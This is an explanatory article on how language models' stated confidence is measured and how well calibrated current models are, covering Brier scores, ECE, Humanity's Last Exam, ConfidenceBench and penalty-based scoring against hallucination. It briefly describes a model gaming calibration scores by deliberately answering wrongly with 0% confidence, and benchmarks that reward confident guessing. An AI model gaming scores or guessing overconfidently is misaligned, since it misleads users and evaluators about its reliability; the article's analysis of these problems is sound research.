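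Many papers plot the error rate, which they call selective risk, instead of accuracy. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the usual summary, the area under this curve (AURC), where lower is better. With ties broken at random, the example model's AURC is about 0.27 and the rival's is 0.40. AURC depends on accuracy as well as discrimination. A model that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer the same confidence has an AURC of 0.10. A model that gets six of the ten questions right can't score better than 0.113, even if it ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

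The error rate at a fixed coverage is easier to interpret, and *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports it at 80% and 90% coverage. But a model that uses only a few confidence values may not match those levels exactly. The example model can answer either half the questions or all of them.

### What goes into a Brier score

The Brier score mixes calibration, discrimination and accuracy. A formula by the meteorologist Allan Murphy from 1973, which Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out in detail, separates them:

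Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is Σ (n_b / N) × (conf_b − acc_b)². It measures miscalibration, so despite its name, lower is better. It is the square of the RMS calibration error.
- Resolution is Σ (n_b / N) × (acc_b − acc)², where acc is the overall accuracy. It measures how much accuracy differs between the model's confidence levels.
- Uncertainty is acc × (1 − acc). This is the Brier score of a model that always states its overall accuracy.

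The formula is exact if every bin contains a single confidence value. It follows from a standard result about variance: the spread of the outcomes is the spread between the groups plus the average spread within them. For the two models, and for the example model after correcting its confidence to 80% and 40%, the figures are:

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
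| Example model | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.225 |
| Rival | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Example model, corrected | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The example model beats the rival because its resolution is larger than its miscalibration. Siegert defines a useful forecast this way and shows how easily a forecast can fall short. In Siegert's example, an event has a probability of 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% or 55%, each equally often. The forecaster always gives the correct probability, except that it says 100% when the probability is 55%. That one mistake raises miscalibration to 0.034, above the resolution of 0.029, so the forecaster would score better by saying 30% every time.

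Resolution is a slightly odd measure of discrimination because it ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a classifier that always predicts the opposite of the truth has the highest possible resolution. Its AUROC would be 0. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the three-part split to every proper score, including the logarithmic one.

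The uncertainty term is a particular problem for language models. Weather forecasters in the same city all predict the same rain, so the term is the same for each of them. But testers usually score a language model on whether its own answers are right, so the term depends on the model's accuracy and is highest when that accuracy is 50%.

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 four-option questions. Its baseline is 0.1875, the expected Brier score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Five models did worse, but even a perfectly calibrated model can score worse than this baseline. Any model with an accuracy between 25% and 75% would do so if it always stated its exact accuracy, as would the rival in the ten-question example, which has perfect calibration and 60% accuracy. The lowest-ranked model, Gemini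 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The uncertainty term can't exceed 0.25, so miscalibration must account for part of that score.

Forecasters with very different abilities can also get similar Brier scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 with 82.7% accuracy, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105 with 70.5% accuracy. A skill score can adjust for accuracy. It is calculated as 1 − (Brier score / uncertainty), which is 0 for a model that always states its overall accuracy and 1 for perfect confidence. Gemini's skill score is about 0.28 and the volunteer's is about 0.50, so the volunteer's confidence was considerably more informative. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, although for the Brier version the gain from dishonest reports becomes negligible in large samples.

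A model could get a perfect Brier score and ECE by deliberately answering every question wrongly with 0% confidence. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) raise this as a problem for training in *CALIBER*, and therefore reward correct answers as well as good calibration. It is also a reason for testers to report accuracy alongside any score of confidence.

### What is wrong with ECE?

ECE's main statistical faults come from its bins. If a bin is too wide, overconfidence and underconfidence inside it cancel out. Suppose a model gets three out of five right at 90% confidence and four out of five right at 60%. With separate bins, the ECE is 0.25. With one bin, it is only 0.05, the difference between 75% average confidence and 70% accuracy. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, the binned calibration error is never higher than the true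 error. In the paper's test of an image classifier on 25,000 images, 15 bins gave an RMS calibration error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true figure was at least twice as high.

ECE also depends on where the bin edges fall. Suppose the rival gives 60.1% to its right answers and 59.9% to its wrong ones. If 60% is the edge between two bins, its ECE jumps from 0 to 0.479, because one bin contains only right answers and the other only wrong ones. If both values fall in the same bin, the ECE stays close to 0. The exact calibration error, which doesn't use bins, makes the same jump. A change of a tenth of a percentage point should not affect a measure of calibration so much.

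In small samples, ECE has the opposite problem and comes out too high. Chance creates gaps between confidence and accuracy, and these don't cancel out because ECE ignores their sign. If the rival really does have a 60% chance of getting each question right, it is perfectly calibrated, but it won't get exactly six right in every set of ten. Its ECE over many such tests would average 0.12, not far from the example model's 0.15. With 1,000 questions, the average would fall to about 0.012. More bins make the problem worse because each bin has fewer answers. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier with 200 examples and 15 bins, and ECE consistently showed a large error. They found that this upward bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models.

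Using more bins reduces the first bias but increases the second. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. They recommend bins with equal numbers of answers and either of two corrected estimators. One estimates the error due to chance and subtracts it. The other uses as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. They also used ECE to choose between three ways of correcting the confidence of ten image classifiers. With standard ECE they chose the best way for three classifiers, and with the second corrected estimator they did so for seven. *V-ECE* (2026) instead estimates the relation between confidence and accuracy on one part of the data and measures the error on another.

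Błasiok and Nakkiran replace the bins with smoothing. At each point t on the confidence scale, their SmoothECE averages the differences between outcome and confidence, giving more weight to answers with confidence near t. It then adds up the absolute values over the whole scale:

SmoothECE = ∫ | (1/N) × Σ K(t, pᵢ) × (yᵢ − pᵢ) | dt

K is a bell curve centred on pᵢ, adjusted at the ends of the scale. The method uses the one width that equals the resulting score, so the tester doesn't have to choose it. For the example model, SmoothECE is 0.15, the same as ECE, because both groups are overconfident.

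Smoothing removes the arbitrary bin edges and the sudden jumps in the score. SmoothECE builds on *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022), which defines miscalibration as the distance d to the nearest perfectly calibrated set of predictions. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that SmoothECE lies between d/2 and 2√d. The rival with 60.1% and 59.9% would be perfectly calibrated if every prediction moved by 0.001, so its SmoothECE is at most 0.063, compared with an ECE of 0.479.

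SmoothECE does not remove the effect of chance in small samples. For a model that always gives the same confidence, SmoothECE and ECE are identical, including the average of 0.12 on ten questions. Błasiok and Nakkiran say that separate bins are reasonable when a forecaster uses only a few values, like Finnish rain forecasts in multiples of 10%. Similarly, when chatbots state their confidence in multiples of five, each number can have its own bin if enough answers share it. Smoothing is more useful for token confidence, which can take any value.

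ECE doesn't measure discrimination, however the bins are chosen. The rival's score of 0 is correct, but it doesn't help identify the four wrong answers. This can mislead researchers who try to improve calibration through training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the reasoning model Qwen3-8B with a reward based on the Brier score. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC didn't improve. The model had mostly moved between a few high confidence values, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

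### Which score answers which question?

| Practical question | Score | Example model | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can users take the stated confidence at face value? | ECE, with a reliability diagram | 0.15 | 0 |
| Is the model too confident overall? | Average confidence minus accuracy | +0.15 | 0 |
| Which answers should a person check first? | AUROC | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| How accurate is the model if it skips half the questions? | Accuracy at 50% coverage | 80% | 60% |
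| How useful is the confidence for decisions with varied stakes? | Brier score | 0.225 | 0.24 |
| What if confident errors are especially costly? | Logarithmic score | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Researchers disagree about which of these measures should take priority. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark to report a calibration score, and consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it doesn't show whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Ferrer and Ramos think calibration metrics should play no part in judging a finished system. They point out that a slightly miscalibrated system can be much more useful than a calibrated one that always states its average accuracy as its confidence, and that developers can often fix miscalibration afterwards with a simple correction. They would use calibration metrics only to find out whether a system needs such a correction, and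 proper scores for everything else.

Ferrer and Ramos are right that expected calibration error (ECE) should not decide which model is better. But they go too far in saying that calibration has no practical role when nobody can change the system, because users who know a model's record can still adjust its stated confidence. Their case for relying on proper scores alone is also weaker for language models, because it applies to systems that all predict the same outcomes. When each model is scored on its own answers, a lower Brier score may only mean that the model's accuracy is further from 50%.

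The safest practice is to report accuracy, the Brier score and AUROC together, with a reliability diagram that shows the number of answers at each confidence level. ECE is a reasonable addition if the tester states the bins and compares the result with the ECE a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance on the same number of questions.

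## How well calibrated are models when they answer questions?

Language models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The size of this error depends largely on which questions testers choose, but also on the model and how they obtain its confidence.

### Before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. OpenAI measured the model's confidence by the token probabilities of the four answer letters. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 before post-training, which is close to perfect, and 0.074 after. Both figures are a little low because the method counted the probability of every option, not just the chosen one. Many options are wrong and have a probability near zero, which reduces the average error.

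One likely cause is that pre-training and reinforcement learning reward different things. Suppose the evidence gives option B a 70% chance of being right and option C 30%. In pre-training, a model does best by assigning exactly those probabilities, whereas reinforcement learning rewards correct answers. A model that always picks B is right 70% of the time, while one that picks B 70% of the time and C 30% of the time is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model's probability for B towards 100%, even though B still has only a 70% chance of being right.

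Other work suggests that models keep much of their information about which answers are likely to be right after post-training. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that a post-trained model's token probabilities looked badly calibrated, but that flattening them all by one fixed amount corrected most of the problem. Stated confidence can also be well calibrated after post-training, as Tian and colleagues found for GPT-4 on trivia. In GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated than token probabilities, which tended to be higher.

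Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is flawed because their models reasoned in text before choosing a letter. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", it will give the letter C a very high probability whether or not C is right. The same problem makes GPT-4's 2023 figures a poor guide to current reasoning models, and most recent tests use stated confidence instead of letter probabilities.

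### Humanity's Last Exam

The most widely reported calibration figures come from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions assembled by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. About 41% are mathematics, and roughly three-quarters require a short written answer rather than multiple choice. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026) prompt each model for its reasoning, a final answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. A second model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the official one. The calibration score is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, in percentage points.

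Seven of the eight models in the main results of the *Humanity's Last Exam* paper had calibration errors above 70%. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89%. Errors have since fallen. The top entry on Scale Labs' December 2026 leaderboard for the exam has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%.

Much of this fall in RMS error follows arithmetically from higher accuracy. If a model states 100% confidence in every answer, its RMS error is 100% minus its accuracy. That error would be 97.3% at 2.7% accuracy and 45.2% at 54.8% accuracy, with no change in the model's stated confidence.

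A fairer comparison divides each model's error by the error it would have had if it were always certain. The figures below for the three most recent models come from Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces Scale AI's results as of May 2026. The rest come from Phan and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain | Ratio |
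|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 97.3% | 0.91 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 92.0% | 0.90 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75% | 92.2% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | 78.4% | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 74.7% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 63.8% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 55.7% | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 53.6% | 0.95 |

The error fell by 12 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 Pro, but the ratio did not improve. The error fell by 21 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the ratio got slightly worse. The December leader's ratio is 0.86, not far from that of a model that is always certain.

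Some models really are better calibrated than others, though. The second and third entries on the December leaderboard have almost the same accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but their calibration errors are 20% and 51%, so accuracy can't explain the difference. An RMS calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the second-placed model's average confidence was at most about 67%. The third-placed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, has an error close to what it would have been with 100% confidence in every answer.

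Some models already had low calibration errors in 2025. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han (2025) reported that both models had significantly lower errors than their predecessors. By August 2025, an earlier version of the leaderboard, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, included a model with 20.3% accuracy and a 34% error, which was lower than the December 2026 leader's.

### How the choice of questions creates overconfidence

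Contributors to HLE had to submit questions that leading models got wrong. A multiple-choice question passed if the models did no better on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

This filter can make a perfectly calibrated model look badly overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 candidate questions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right. The organisers throw out those 900 and keep the 100 it got wrong. On the finished exam, the model is still 90% confident in its answers, but its accuracy is zero.

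The filter also affects models the organisers did not use for it, to the extent that they make the same mistakes. Newer models probably share fewer mistakes with the 2024 models, which may account for some of the fall in errors. Wrong answers in the official key make models look more overconfident, because a confident answer that is right is then marked wrong.

Phan and colleagues argue that models should recognise when such questions exceed their abilities. That is a reasonable goal, but the models are given one question at a time, without being told that earlier models failed it. A person who knew how the exam was made would lower their confidence on every question. HLE's calibration errors therefore don't show how overconfident models would be on ordinary questions, even hard ones. They are more useful for comparing models of similar accuracy, such as the second and third entries, since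 both were tested on the same exam.

### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026, is much smaller. ffrench-Constant and colleagues kept its 200 questions private so that they would not end up in training data. There are 50 of each of four kinds:

- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble is after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table.
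- Calculations in which one slip leads to a plausible wrong answer.
- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter book.
- Unknowable facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

The models were told to give an answer and a probability from 0 to 100, with 25 meaning a random guess. Each of the 15 models answered every question three times.

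Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score of the 15 models, at 0.103. Opus was less accurate (76.0% against 82.7%), so its confidence must have been more informative. Its skill score is about 0.44, against Gemini's 0.28.

Five models did worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Even a perfectly calibrated model can do worse than that baseline, so the skill score is a better test, and a model passes it by scoring above 0. Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 0, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to 0, Sonnet 4 was slightly below, and Flash-Lite was far below, at about −0.48. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's confidence levels were either close to 25% or above 80%, and they had little relation to whether its answers were right.

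On the unknowable questions, the stronger models usually stated 25% confidence, as they should, but were right far more than a quarter of the time. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call this underconfidence and consider it preferable to overconfidence. But nobody should beat chance by much on a question whose answer can't be known. The models may have used clues in the options, for instance because one colour is more common for kiosks than the others. In that case some of these questions were not unknowable, and the models' mistake was that their stated confidence didn't account for the clues.

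The benchmark has several other limits:

- The human comparison rests on a single volunteer, who had one minute per question and can't stand for people in general.
- The reported margins come from rerunning the same 200 questions. They leave out the luck involved in choosing those questions, which could easily move a score by 0.01. The top few places are therefore not secure.
- When a model refused to answer, the testers gave it a random answer with 25% confidence, which is perfect calibration by construction. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time. Most refusals on the word-lookup questions were about copyright, so they had nothing to do with doubt.
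- Nobody outside the team can check the questions, and all of them are in English and multiple-choice.

ConfidenceBench is good evidence that recent models differ widely in the quality of their stated confidence, but only weak evidence for any particular ranking of the top models.

### Hard tests and easy tests

Michael and colleagues registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose their main analyses after seeing the results. They used five existing question sets and LifeEval, their own test about age at death. The averages below are calculated from their reported results for each of the eleven models.

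| Question set | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR, logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| HaluEval, judging whether a supplied answer is right | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| BoolQ, true-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| SciQ, science questions | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN, reading comprehension | 82% | 94% | −12 |

The models were overconfident on the three sets with the lowest accuracy and underconfident on the two with the highest. On reading comprehension, OpenAI's o3 was right 97.7% of the time, but its average confidence was 75.5%. Underconfidence is also a problem, because a user who trusted o3's confidence figures would waste time checking correct answers.

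The study's nine-point average overconfidence therefore depends on its mix of questions, about two-thirds of which come from BoolQ and HaluEval. With only the science and reading questions, the study would have found language models underconfident.

The study has some weaknesses. The comparison of hard and easy question sets was not part of the registered plan. Michael and colleagues also kept only the questions that every model answered in a usable form, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They dropped 54 replies in which a model wrote something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", which removed a few cases where the model did express doubt.

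LifeEval gives stronger evidence because its questions differ only in the person's age and sex and in how close the guess has to be. Michael and colleagues calculated the slope at which each model's overconfidence grew as the best achievable success rate fell. A slope of 0 means confidence falls in step with the real chances, and a slope of 1 means it doesn't fall at all. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so it was about as confident of guessing an age at death to within one year as to within twenty. The average slope was 0.73 for models classed as chat models and 0.17 for those classed as reasoning models.

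*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports the same pattern in 12 models, all of which were more overconfident on a hard set of tasks than on a standard set. Claude went from 2.5 points of underconfidence on the standard set to 19.6 points of overconfidence on the hard set, and GPT went from 10.8 points of overconfidence to 37.2.

### Do larger models have better calibration?

The evidence that larger models do better is mixed. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that the larger model of each generation always had the better Brier score, but in their own results GPT-5 with low reasoning effort scored 0.141, worse than the smaller GPT-5 Mini (0.131) and GPT-5 Nano (0.133). This exception means the rule has not been established. It doesn't show that smaller models are better, because the differences are small compared with the variation between runs and Nano's refusals helped its score.

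Larger models are also usually more accurate, which by itself tends to improve their Brier scores on this benchmark. GPT-5 at standard effort, Mini and Nano all have skill scores of about 0.35.

Michael and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both models come from the same company and generation, which makes this a cleaner comparison of size than most. The larger model had a lower ECE on all five existing question sets, though usually by only a few hundredths. On LifeEval its ECE was higher, at 0.185 against the smaller model's 0.142. Its guesses were better, but its average confidence was 12 points higher.

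### Does reasoning improve calibration?

LifeEval seems to provide the clearest evidence that reasoning models are better calibrated than chat models. The reasoning models had an average expected calibration error of 0.037, against 0.150 for the chat models. Their guesses about age at death were only slightly better, so almost all of the difference is in their confidence. The correlation between stated confidence and the real probability of success was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. Reasoning models also gave fewer round figures, with 61% being multiples of five, compared with 91% for chat models.

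Some models may have memorised the life tables used for scoring. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 look for signs of this in the models' explanations. It found strong signs in 72% of DeepSeek-R1's replies, 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 50% of o3's, but in fewer than 1% of those from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Memorisation can't fully explain good calibration, because the two Claude models still had low ECEs of 0.040 and 0.063.

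A bigger problem is that the study sorted models by how companies market them. On the logic puzzles, where long reasoning helps a lot, the two Claude models were right only 42% and 45% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, was right 97% of the time, as often as the best reasoning models. The Claude models may well have answered without extended reasoning while Flash used it. If so, the Claude models' good calibration on LifeEval came from something other than extended reasoning, such as newer training.

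*Beyond Confidence* allows a closer comparison, between reasoning and ordinary versions of Qwen models of the same size. These are their average overconfidence figures, in percentage points:

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, ordinary | 40.8 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 4B, reasoning | 22.3 | 34.7 |
| Qwen 30B, ordinary | 16.8 | 56.6 |
| Qwen 30B, reasoning | 16.5 | 33.6 |

On hard tasks, the reasoning versions were far less overconfident than the ordinary ones at both sizes. Size made little difference, and the small reasoning model was much less overconfident than the large ordinary one. But reasoning is meant to produce more right answers, which would reduce overconfidence even if the models stated the same confidence as before. These figures don't show how much of the drop came from more right answers and how much from changes in stated confidence.

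Results on HLE suggest that higher accuracy can account for most of the improvement. On its text-only questions, in August 2025 results reproduced by Wikipedia, the reasoning models gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B had an accuracy of about 15% and calibration errors of 76% and 78%. Kimi K2 Instruct, an ordinary chat model, had an accuracy of 4.7% and an error of 82%. The reasoning models' errors were lower, but they were 0.90 and 0.92 of what each model would have had at the same accuracy if it had always claimed 100% confidence, compared with 0.86 for Kimi. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than the original, at 14.0% against 8.5%, but its calibration error was also higher, at 78% against 73%.

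More reasoning may help a model up to a point. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 with low effort to 0.117 with standard effort, but was 0.121 with high effort. The gain from low to standard is only a little larger than the variation between runs. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite work in which training for reasoning made models worse at declining unanswerable questions.

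Reasoning usually reduces overconfidence on hard questions, mainly because the model gets more of them right. It is less clear whether reasoning also makes models better at judging their own answers. LifeEval's results suggest that it does, but a convincing test would compare the same model with reasoning on and off, on questions where its accuracy stays about the same.

The named models in these comparisons all date from before the summer of 2026. Published rankings often leave out calibration for newer models. Scale Labs' leaderboard lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 with an accuracy of 46.12% but doesn't report its calibration error. In October 2026, Scale Labs ranked models on a newer version of the exam, HLE-Diamond, by accuracy alone, with Gemini 4 Argon at 53.2%. Accuracy at that level limits the calibration error of a model that is always certain, but it doesn't show whether the model's confidence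 would help a user spot its wrong answers.

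## Do models know when not to answer?

When a model is uncertain, it can give an answer with low confidence or decline by responding "I don't know." Models still answer many questions they should decline. One likely reason is that most tests give no credit for declining.

### Why most tests reward guessing

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing has the higher average score whenever the model has any chance of being right, so under this scoring a model should never abstain.

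Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this helps explain why language models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. They examined ten influential benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has language models rate replies to real user requests. Under its instructions, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

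Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

GPT-5-mini scored lower than o4-mini on accuracy, but o4-mini gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was right 21.8% of the time and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower at first because it declined to answer more questions.

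### Where the false answers come from

Kalai and colleagues separately argue that good calibration in pre-training leads a model to produce false statements. Suppose a model has to complete "was born on" for a person whose birthday was not in its training data. It has learned that a date comes next, but nothing in the data favors one date over another. A calibrated model would spread its probability over all 365 dates, so whichever date it generated would almost certainly be wrong.

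The general version of the argument links a model's rate of false output to its error rate in sorting true statements from false ones. In the sorting task, half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods, and each is classified as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on this task, provided that false answers far outnumber true ones. A model can learn to sort spellings well because they follow patterns, but birthdays have no pattern to learn. In a simplified setting, the rate of false output is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, a pre-trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

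This result assumes training data without errors, so real models could do worse. But it applies only to models that are still calibrated as predictors of text. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Post-training could in principle move a model towards that behaviour, so it matters how tests are scored.

### Putting the penalty in the question

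A test can discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues, argues that tests should also state the penalty in the question, so that the model can take it into account. In the proposed format, the question includes an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

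This penalty makes t the break-even point. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its average score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive when the model's confidence p is above the threshold t and negative when it is below. With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 70% sure would gain 0.7 points on average from being right and lose 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 from being wrong, for a net loss of 0.2, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence, it would have a net gain of 0.2.

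| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 70% confidence | Average score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.7 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 | +0.5 |

(The preprint gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. With that penalty the threshold would be two-thirds, and a 70% guess would gain 0.1.)

The Brier score averages over all thresholds, whereas this method tests one at a time and doesn't need the model to state a number. The ideal, which the preprint calls "behavioural calibration", is for a model to answer exactly when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold, whatever that threshold is.

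Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers each question twice and says "I don't know" if the two answers disagree. On the ordinary questions, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the questions stated a rule equivalent to a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised all four models' scores, including GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

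Stating the rule in the question also changed how the models behaved without the safeguard. Under a one-point penalty, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the rule was left out and 0.22 when it was included. The models were still badly overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues report that the safeguard helps at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less convincing because they replaced the safeguard there with a different procedure, which picks the better of the two answers and never abstains. Applying a penalty only in scoring, without telling the model, also favoured the original safeguard. The main reasons to tell the model the penalty are that it's fairer and that it shows whether the model can adjust to different stakes.

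### Objections to the proposal

People rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be, so Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without a stated penalty are more realistic. But they argue that the right penalty depends on the user and the situation, so developers can't agree on one unless the question states it. This is a good reason to state penalties in a test, but it doesn't show that a model that obeys them will also be careful when none is stated.

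OpenAI's blog post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that hallucination won't disappear as models become more accurate, because some real questions have no available answer and accuracy will therefore never reach 100%. Search tools don't remove the problem either, since a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards guessing whenever the search fails.

The three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" are also crude, and Kalai and colleagues present them as a deliberate simplification. The categories treat all errors alike, though overstating how much weight a lift can carry is worse than making up the meaning of an acronym. They also leave out responses that hedge, omit a doubtful detail or ask what the user means.

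The weakest part of the argument is the claim about causes. The experiment shows that accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look bad, but not how much developers rely on those scores when they train and choose models. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it loses accuracy by abstaining on most SimpleQA questions, so the incentive is clearly not decisive. Grading probably contributes to hallucination, but nobody has measured by how much.

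### From SimpleQA to AA-Omniscience

Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024. It has 4,326 short-answer questions, such as when the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. A language model grades each reply as right, wrong or not attempted.

Wei and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. Answers with higher stated confidence were right more often, and larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones, but all of them overstated their confidence. When the researchers asked each question 100 times, the frequency of a model's most common answer was a better guide to its accuracy, and the two roughly matched for OpenAI's o1-preview. To be included, most questions had to be ones that an earlier OpenAI model answered incorrectly, so, as with Humanity's Last Exam, some of the overconfidence came from how the questions were chosen.

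In 2025, Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. Companies often report only accuracy on SimpleQA, but Kalai and colleagues point out that its creators didn't intend this.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) includes the penalty for wrong answers in its main score. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answer without search or other tools. The prompt tells them that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer, but doesn't state the penalty. A grading model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

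The main score, originally called the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question scores 0. Subtracting one point for each error corresponds to a confidence threshold of t = 0.5, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure.

Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate:

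Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This is the share of questions the model answered wrongly out of all those it did not get fully right.

At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Artificial Analysis' revised *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Subtracting the score from the accuracy shows that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It did not get 21% fully right, so its hallucination rate was 12/21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between 51% and 63%.

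In the table, figures marked "about" come from the same arithmetic:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1) | 79% | about 57% | 67 |

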